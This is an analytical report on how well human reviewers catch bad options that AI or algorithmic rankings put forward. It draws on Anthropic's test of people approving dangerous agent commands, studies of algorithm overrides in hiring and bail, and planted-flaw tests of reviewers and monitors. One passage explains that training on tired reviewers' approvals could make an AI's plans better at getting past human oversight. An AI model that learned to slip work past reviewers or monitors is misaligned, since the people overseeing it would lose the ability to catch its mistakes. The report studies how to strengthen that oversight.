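The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught only from the check's 937 to 943. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Presumably some commands looked more harmless than others to both people and software. A person who reviews only what an automated check allows may therefore catch a smaller share than their overall detection rate suggests.

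Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while the automated check's performance did not decline. That 5% is barely above the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary work, so by then the testers were approving commands almost indiscriminately.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. If people who click quickly tend to get through more prompts, those who saw it late may have been less careful from the start, which could explain some of the fall.

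The study also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check rejected safe commands. A check that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or not, would have got the same result. Auto mode evidently doesn't do that, since one customer reports that only about 10% of its sessions include a block, but the comparison would be more convincing with both false rejection rates.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, although the people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't.

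There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to other kinds of review. Anthropic was justifying a change to its product. The testers had no stake in the code, whereas a programmer who might lose a week's work has some reason to read the prompt. Each request was for a single action, with no ranking or alternatives to compare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

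A recruiter who signs off one shortlist of five names a week probably reviews too few names at a time for detection to decline in this way. The decline is more likely to affect a recruiter who handles 20 vacancies in a day and so sees 100 names, nearly all of them plausible.

### Fatigue, habit and rarity

The testers who saw the dangerous command late may have been tired. Clicking "approve" may have become a habit that no longer felt like a decision. They may also have seen so many safe commands, at least 50 in a row, that they expected more of them and needed more evidence to believe that this one was dangerous.

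The cause of the decline matters because a break should cure fatigue, but the habit will probably return with the next familiar prompt, and a rested reviewer will still expect bad options to be rare. Anthropic's data can't separate these three explanations, since all of them predict that detection falls over the session. However, fatigue can't be the main reason for the low detection rate, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

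There is some evidence that Claude Code users approve requests out of habit. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The contrast suggests that they are willing to say no when a request seems to deserve thought. It isn't proof, because most permission prompts are safe, and users may reject a good plan because they have changed their minds. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

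The evidence on rarity is better, because psychologists have varied it directly. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool, such as a hammer. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group, using simulated airport luggage, found that when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items stayed much the same. They missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. This is sensible when nearly everything is safe and both mistakes are equally bad, but it works badly when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

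The effect has not appeared in every experiment. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct an answer they had just given, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many of those misses had apparently been hasty key presses, closer to habit than to considered judgement. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a test with harder luggage pictures, and people still missed many of the rare targets.

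Results in radiology are also mixed. David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that readers' accuracy hardly changed when the share of abnormal chest images fell from 28% to 2%. But they used an accuracy measure designed to ignore how readily readers call an image abnormal, so it could easily have missed this effect.

The most relevant test of working professionals took place in a hospital's breast-screening service. In 2013, Wolfe and two colleagues published a study in which they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They may have concentrated harder because they knew it was a test, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

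Removing bad options from a list before review can therefore make the reviewer less effective at catching the rest. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 options are bad, and the reviewer misses rare items at the rates in Wolfe's first experiment. When 10% of the options are bad, the reviewer misses 16% of the bad ones and approves 160. If an automated filter first removes 900 bad options, about 1% of the remaining options are bad, and the reviewer misses 30% of the 100 bad ones left and approves 30. The filter is still well worth having, but it reduces bad approvals only about fivefold while reducing bad options tenfold.

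A very wide search has the opposite effect on the mix, because it fills the shortlist with false high scorers. A reviewer who noticed this would presumably become more suspicious, but reviewers notice only the bad options they catch. On a list that is 10% bad, a reviewer with d = 0.136 finds a bad option about once in 74 items, and may reasonably conclude that bad options are rare. Drug chemists learn otherwise when laboratory results come back, but a recruiter may wait a year to find out and by then has probably forgotten the CV.

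### When overload leads to blanket rejection

Reviewers with too much to read may approve work without checking it or reject whole categories unread, depending on which causes them less trouble. Refusing a permission prompt interrupts the programmer's own work, but turning down a stranger's code causes a maintainer very little trouble. In the ICO's case study, hiring managers read the applications marked green and rejected those marked red after a glance.

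*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for contributions that maintainers had labelled as AI slop, meaning low-value work generated by AI. It found 1,786, in only 76 of the projects. Such contributions were very rare until the autumn of 2025, but the projects received 342 in May 2026 alone. The projects closed 97.9% of them without merging, half within about six hours.

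The study counted 439 of 1,779 contributions, or 25%, for which maintainers gave no reason, although its text says this happened in most cases. Two projects accounted for 339 of the 439, and the figure in the other 74 projects was about 10%. For another 117 contributions, the only reason maintainers gave was that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave the same reason for 54 more. At most about 65% had a more specific explanation, such as a wrong fix, a duplicate or a breach of the project's rules on AI.

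A lack of reply from maintainers doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The researchers suggest fatigue as one explanation, but a project may have a policy of not replying, or maintainers may have discussed the contribution elsewhere. A quick decision doesn't prove it either. Before AI coding tools existed, projects also typically handled contributions in less than a day, and merged about 85% of them.

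Maintainers' limited time makes blanket rejection understandable. Half of the flagged contributions changed 37 lines or more. At 200 lines an hour, 37 lines take 11 minutes, so a maintainer could review about 43 such contributions in eight hours. Transformers, the AI software project with the most flagged contributions, had 454. Reviewing those at the same pace would take about 84 hours, on top of the time needed for all other submissions.

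Rejecting everything that looks AI-written can work as a filter if AI-written contributions are worse on average. Suppose a project receives 100 contributions from people, 20 of them bad, and 100 from AI, 60 of them bad. If the maintainers reject all the AI contributions unread, the bad share falls from 40% to 20%. They catch 75% of the bad contributions and lose a third of the good ones (d = 0.75, f = 0.33), while spending almost no time.

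Rejecting options by their origin does not help with an AI-generated shortlist, because every option comes from the same search and the reviewer would have to reject the whole list.

Other maintainers accept most of what AI agents send them. In the earlier study of AI-written refactorings, which tidy up existing code, projects merged 322 of 438. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* has usable results from Pylint, the code checker, for 239 of the merged changes. Of these, 129 added at least one new warning, though 73 of them also removed old ones. Most of the new warnings were about things like long lines and missing documentation. Another tool found new security warnings in 27 merged changes, mostly for risky habits, with few serious vulnerabilities. A maintainer could reasonably have seen these warnings and merged the changes anyway.

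The gap between the two studies' merge rates, 0.6% and 73.5%, is therefore weak evidence of how strict maintainers are. The first study includes only contributions that maintainers had already labeled as slop, while the second includes refactorings regardless of what people thought of them. We can't determine d or f from either study, because neither established independently which contributions were good.

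In a survey of 239 code reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that most wouldn't reject code just because AI wrote it. They look for a clear purpose, evidence of testing, and a person who will answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. These may be useful signs of quality, and checking them takes much less time than reading the code. But AI can also easily produce a polished description and a set of tests, so those signs may not stay useful for long.

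Some of the harm from overload probably falls on newcomers. The same survey cites research on 294 projects which estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without the wave of AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may be turning away good work from people they don't know, or one-time contributors may now be sending worse work, in which case maintainers are right to reject more of it.

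### Whether long use erodes reviewing skill

Fatigue passes after a night's sleep, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI also does lasting damage because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the "ironies of automation". When a machine does the routine work, its operators get less practice, yet they still have to step in when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve what AI agents do also get less practice at the underlying work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes, and beginners may never acquire it.

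The argument is plausible, but their paper has no new data, and much of the evidence it cites is indirect. Some of it is developers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise agents. One study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but this doesn't show that they became worse at catching errors. The paper's best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

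That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers say in The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the rate fell for most of the doctors.

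A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall, because the patients may have changed or the doctors may have chosen to use the AI on certain kinds of patient. The researchers add that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, since some of those centres will have started high by luck, but it wouldn't explain a fall in the overall average. A comment published by the Science Media Centre raises the possibility that the doctors kept their skill but put in less effort. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal to investigate rather than an established finding.

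A Norwegian trial has since tested the same idea more directly (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
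|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with fewer than about 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before using it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a fall that large, but it can't rule out one nearly as large, such as from 28% to 23%.

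The trial also has weaknesses. All of the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. Most had used the AI for only around 100 procedures, which may be too few for a skill to fade. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and if they were mostly ignoring it, they had no reason to get worse without it.

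The two studies do not settle whether AI erodes the skill of experienced doctors, and neither is about sign-off. A doctor using detection software still performs the whole colonoscopy, while a recruiter who sees only shortlists may go months without reading an ordinary application. Any loss of skill could therefore be worse among recruiters, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that detection can fall even if reviewers keep their skill, because companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their AI systems. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because the summary reads well, and the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour plans with smooth summaries. The reviewer's judgement then becomes another proxy score, and plans from the next version of the software will be more likely to get past reviewers who are short of time.

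## Whether overriding the ranking helps or hurts

Rejecting more people helps a recruiter who catches too few bad applicants only if enough of the extra rejections are right. The software may be more accurate than the recruiter about most applicants. If so, a stricter recruiter will mostly turn away people who would have done well.

Suppose the software correctly classifies 80% of applicants as good or bad and the recruiter 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 38 of every 100 applicants. The software will be right in 24 of those cases and the recruiter in 14, so a recruiter who overrides the software at every disagreement will be wrong in 63% of the overrides. To do better than the software alone, the recruiter has to pick out the disagreements where the software is wrong.

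### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An algorithm marked each applicant green, yellow or red based on an online questionnaire. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made with the questionnaire in use.

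Half of the workers left within about three months, and the firms spent the first weeks of each job on paid training. The researchers therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. People stayed about 25% longer once a workplace had introduced the test.

A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with others at the same workplace. Workplaces with a similarly high exception rate gained only about 9% from the test.

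At the firms that recorded output per hour, making exceptions to the ranking didn't bring in more productive workers either, so managers there don't seem to have been accepting workers who would leave sooner in order to get faster ones.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. Passed-over yellows and greens stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. These applicants were eventually hired, so they may have been better than the typical applicant a manager passed over.

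Nobody assigned exception rates at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely. The study covers only simple work done alone, and because it is more than a decade old, it is better evidence about managers' habits than about current software.

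### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured overrides more directly. They examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. It was a simple points system, so this evidence too is partly dated. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

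Judges may override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, which is not evidence of their skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. The researchers estimated this by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone below a given score, which they could do because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

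On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

The two groups of judges used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier finding that a reviewer needs information that is missing from the score and relevant to the target.

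### Recruiters and software scoring the same interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on whether experienced recruiters can tell which applicants will do well. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States in 2024. A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters separately scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool used only transcripts. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn.

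The table shows how much an applicant's chance of each outcome rose, in percentage points, when the score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

The last two figures for recruiters are indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers used both scores to predict a new job, the effect of the recruiters' score shrank from 3.9 points to 0.9. So once an employer had the AI score, a recruiter's score for the same interview added almost nothing to the prediction.

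Neither score strongly predicted who found a new job, though. The AI score explained about 2% of the variation, and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone will do it well. Most of the largest American companies use this tool, so some applicants may have found work because another employer's software scored the same answers highly. The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the experiment shows whether the AI or the recruiters were more accurate, but not what happens when one overrules the other.

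### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best evidence for letting people overrule a score comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some records as zero when they weren't, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

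De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the call workers' decisions. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in this range whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had apparently recognised risk that the displayed score understated.

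The result was weaker for scores that were too high, which are closer to the problem of false high scorers. When the tool flagged a family as very high risk, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those flagged by mistake. If a mistaken flag counts as a bad option, they rejected 43% of the bad options and at most 34% of the good ones. By the odds rule, this cuts the odds of bad to good by only about 14%, or slightly more. Below the highest range of scores, workers hardly distinguished overrated families from correctly rated ones.

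The workers had unusually good information, much more than a recruiter gets from a score and a polished CV. They had heard the call, and they could open the same government records that the tool had misread. Like the maintainers who turned down code that had passed its tests, they could see things the score didn't reflect. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well. Most of the scoring errors were small, and even a correct score is only a proxy for a child's safety.

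### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in sign-off. The paper reports differences in performance in standard deviations.

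People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23. Combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

One experiment they cite used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone got 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

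The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers newer systems. It used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments might explain that.

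Pooling opinions can work better than giving one person the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes.

These averages are a good reason not to expect a reviewer to improve ordinary decisions, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters. The experiments in the 2024 analysis used between about 15 and 500 different images. If one case in 1,000 is a disaster, a set of 15 has a 1.5% chance of including one and a set of 500 has a 39% chance. Catching one disaster in a set of 500 would raise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because most accuracy measures count all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues say that it may be worth keeping people involved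 if they prevent rare and very serious errors, even when the AI is better on average.

That defence has to be tested in each setting, because people may be no better at the cases where mistakes do the most harm. Angelova and colleagues repeated their bail analysis counting only new violent crimes, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, so the judges' poor average can't be explained by their preventing the worst crimes.

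### One costly mistake in a thousand

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions, one of which would lose it 500 units if carried out. A reviewer wrongly overturns 50 of the 999 good ones, and each mistake loses 2 units, or 100 in total.

If the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching the bad option, review prevents a loss of 250 units on average. After subtracting the 100, the organisation gains 150. If the chance is 5%, review prevents an average loss of only 25 units, and the organisation ends up 75 units worse off. The organisation breaks even if the chance is 20%.

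Judged by accuracy, review looks very poor in both cases. Approving everything would be right 99.9% of the time, while even a reviewer who always caught the bad option would be right only 95% of the time.

In general, review pays for itself, before counting the reviewer's time, if

d / f > (good options × cost of losing one) / (bad options × cost of approving one)

Here the right-hand side is 999 × 2 / 500, or about 4, so the reviewer must be at least four times as likely to reject a bad option as a good one. The table applies the same costs to reviewers from earlier examples.

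| Reviewer | d | f | Loss prevented | Cost of false rejections | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 450 | 200 | +250 |
| Experts checking ratings of teaching videos | 0.44 | 0.10 | 220 | 200 | +20 |
| Testers facing dangerous commands | 0.136 | 0.03 | 68 | 60 | +8 |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 0.03 | 25 | 60 | −35 |

The costs are invented, so the signs in the last column mean little for real programmers or teachers. But a modest fall in detection can turn a useful review into a wasteful one. Even the gain of 150 units disappears if the reviewer's time costs more than 0.15 units per review.

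A wider search may add more bad options, which would lower the ratio the reviewer needs. If two in 1,000 options are bad, that ratio is only about 2. If four or more are bad, even rejecting options at random beats approving them all, so the organisation would do better to scrap the list than to approve it unread. However, d may also fall as the search widens.

Organisations will find it hard to learn this from experience. An organisation that makes 100 decisions a month would meet the costly option about once every ten months. In the other nine months, it would see only delays and good options lost, and might reasonably conclude that review was a waste of money.

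A bad data-entry hire usually wastes only some weeks of training, so the average outcome matters most and the case for deferring to the test is strong. That case is weaker when one approval could delete a company's records.

### When approving everything is rational

A reviewer may approve everything because they lack the information to judge the options, rather than because they are lazy or in awe of the software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager may have the right to choose a project, but if only a subordinate knows which projects are good, the subordinate in effect chooses.

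An informed superior picks whatever they prefer. A poorly informed one, according to *Formal and Real Authority*, "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal for fear of choosing something worse. The standard example is an overloaded superior, who has too many decisions to look into most of them. Urgency also makes rubber-stamping more likely.

In the example with 1,000 decisions, approving everything loses 500 units and rejecting everything loses 1,998. So a reviewer who knows nothing about the individual options should approve them all. Rejecting an option makes sense only if the chance that it is bad exceeds about 0.4%. That chance starts at 0.1%, so the reviewer needs a warning sign that is about four times as common among bad options as among good ones. A recruiter who has half a minute per CV may not find such a sign.

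This kind of approval differs from deference to advice, in which people abandon their own correct judgement. Telling uninformed reviewers to be more sceptical would only make them reject more good options. These reviewers need better information or fewer options to review.

In the theory, a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, which partly makes up for the superior's loss of control. A ranking program doesn't provide this benefit, because it doesn't search any harder when someone usually approves its choices.

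Approving a shortlist without reading it stops being rational for the organisation once bad options are common enough, but a reviewer with no information of their own won't know when that happens.

Reviewers also have their own interests. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation gets less blame if the defendant commits a crime. A recruiter may likewise find it safer to approve a bad applicant with a score of 95 than to reject a good applicant with the same score.

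More public pressure doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behaviour soon after the vote.

### A right to veto and a right to re-rank

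A veto lets a reviewer remove an option from the shortlist, while re-ranking also lets them choose what replaces it. Most of the evidence against overrides is about re-ranking. The hiring managers chose yellow or red applicants over green ones. The bail study held each judge's release rate fixed, so it also measured swaps between defendants.

Re-ranking can do much more damage than vetoing if the reviewer knows little. In the earlier bell-curve example with 10,000 applicants, the top scorer should be about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. If a recruiter vetoes the top five on a whim and the company hires the sixth, the expected quality of the hire falls to about 1.6. If the recruiter instead picks a personal favourite from the whole pool for reasons unrelated to the job, it falls to zero, the average for the pool.

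But a veto can't add a good option that the software ranked too low. The child-welfare workers did best with families whose scores were too low, where a right to cancel investigations would not have helped. They did less well with families whose scores were too high, where they needed a veto. Their success therefore supports a right to add options more than sign-off.

The difference between the two rights disappears if vetoes are unlimited, because a recruiter who gets the next name after each rejection can keep rejecting people until a favourite comes up. A limit on vetoes would prevent that, and Hoffman and colleagues cite later theoretical work by Frankel showing that a cap on exceptions is sometimes the best policy. But a fixed cap could stop a careful reviewer from rejecting bad options just when a wide search has filled the list with them.

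The choice should also depend on what the reviewer can find out. A recruiter who calls a university and learns that an applicant's degree is fake has a good reason to veto that applicant, but the call doesn't help the recruiter judge whether the fortieth name on the list is better than the sixth.

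## How to test a sign-off step and make it stronger

A recruiter's veto is useful only if the recruiter uses it on the right applicants. The approval rate doesn't show whether that happens, and it may take a year to see how the people hired perform. A quicker test is to slip applications the company already knows are bad into the recruiter's ordinary work and count how many the recruiter rejects.

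### Planting known bad options

Suppose a company plants 20 bad applications over a few months and quietly withdraws any that the recruiter approves. If the recruiter rejects none of them, the company can be 95% confident that the detection rate, d, is below about 14%, because a recruiter with a 14% detection rate would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time. If the recruiter rejects 10, d could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

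Twenty plants are therefore enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but too few to compare two decent designs. To show reliably that a new dashboard had raised d from 44% to 60%, the company would need about 150 plants with the old dashboard and 150 with the new one.

The company also needs to mix in options that it knows to be good. A recruiter who rejects half of the planted bad options and half of the good ones isn't telling them apart. The company could use old applications from people who went on to do the job well, much as METR used human-written code that projects had already merged. Tests often leave out known good options. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so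 the top reviewer may simply have flagged the most problems, real or not.

Where flaws are planted determines what the test measures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test for companies whose AI agents do much of the work. The company plants flaws across everything the agents do and measures the share that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers catch. For a shortlist, that means adding fake, unsuitable applicants to the candidate pool. If the ranking drops 15 of 20 fake applicants and the recruiter rejects one of the other five, the whole process has stopped 80% of them, but the recruiter has stopped only 20% of those that got through the ranking. The company can use the first figure to judge how safe the process is and the second to judge whether it needs the recruiter.

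### Making the plants realistic

Airports have tested security officers with planted items for years. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the system at a European airport where officers caught 88% of the planted images. They had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they sampled the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

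Even if the officers caught every one of those unrealistic images, they still caught about 82% of the rest, so bad fakes don't explain most of the result. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that officers might look for signs of a fake instead of weapons.

False high scorers are harder to create for a test than fake guns, because each planted option has to be bad and also rank near the top for the same sort of reason as the real ones. The recruiter described earlier went by how well a CV reads, so a test with ordinary bad applicants would have overstated that recruiter's detection rate about sevenfold.

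Past mistakes are probably the best source of planted applications. A company could reuse applications from people it hired because of a very high score and soon regretted hiring, with the names changed. It could also take a CV with an invented degree and rewrite it until the software ranks it in the top five, although this tests only the tricks the company has thought of.

Testing reviewers only with obvious planted errors overstates how well they catch subtle ones. The experts in the *EduPanel* study of teaching videos caught 55% of planted scores that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems checking scientific papers also mostly caught more of the planted errors as the errors became more blatant.

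*EduPanel* also dropped any planted error that an expert couldn't have verified from the video. That makes the test fairer to the experts, but it leaves out a kind of error that gets through in practice. One real video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The overall catch rate of 44% therefore covers only errors that the experts could have caught.

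Another good test is to plant an option with information missing. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors got past every AI reviewer, and in all seven Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A recruiter may likewise notice a suspicious job on a CV more easily than a missing one.

### How planting changes the reviewer

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting extra ones may improve their performance as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 25 of 250 pictures. In one condition, the researchers mixed in another 50 pictures that contained a T and told the students afterwards where each extra T was. The students then found more of the original 25, and their false alarm rate stayed at around 2% or less.

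However, the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted pictures contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because planting made people look first at shapes resembling the planted target. If a company plants only invented degrees, its recruiters may therefore become more careful about checking degrees but not about checking anything else.

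Becker and colleagues say planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. In a fourth experiment, planting helped even when students got no feedback. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that had failed in earlier research, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

In the first experiment, the extra pictures raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. If a company similarly plants many test options for a month, its reviewer will be unusually alert, and the detection rate it measures will probably fall once the planting stops.

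One solution is to plant test options rarely. If one option in 200 is planted, a recruiter has to review 4,000 options to see 20 planted ones. That takes eight weeks at 100 names a day, but 15 years at five names a week. At the slower rate, the company would have to pool results across many recruiters or run a mock session, though people tend to try harder in mock sessions.

The alternative is to keep planting many fakes indefinitely, so that reviewers stay alert. In the first experiment, one picture in six was planted. At that rate, a reviewer would spend an hour and 20 minutes of an eight-hour day on fakes.

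### Picking from further down the ranking

More careful review doesn't help if every option on the shortlist is an artifact, as happens in a wide enough search. The organisation then has to change which options reach the reviewer.

*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) suggests taking options from several parts of the ranking. Its simulations compared the top 100 molecules with a mixed set of 20 from each of five ranges: ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 100,000, and 100,001 to one million. For the larger catalogues, artifacts made up 100% of the top 100 but between 25% and 50% of the mixed set.

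A more drastic approach is to ignore the ranking among the top options. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top fraction of options. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from a random pick from the top 10% is at most 10 times that from a random pick from the whole pool. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times.

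The proof is short. Call the fraction q. Drawing at random from the top q makes each option at most 1/q times as likely to be picked as drawing from the whole pool. Whatever harm the score fails to measure, the expected harm can therefore rise by at most the same factor:

expected harm of a pick from the top q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a pick from the whole pool

If harmful options are rare, picking at random from a large set is unlikely to select one, even when nobody knows which options are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

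The guarantee depends on the fraction of the pool that is shortlisted, not on the pool's size. A shortlist of fixed length is a smaller fraction of a larger pool, so its guarantee weakens as the pool grows. The top 100 out of a billion is one in ten million, and the bound is worthless at that fraction.

The table compares the three methods in the earlier example, where one option in 100,000 is an artifact and artifacts outrank everything else.

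| Candidate pool (N) | Artifacts in the top 100 | Artifacts with 20 picks from each of five ranges | Artifacts with 100 random picks from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 100% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 60% | 0.1% |

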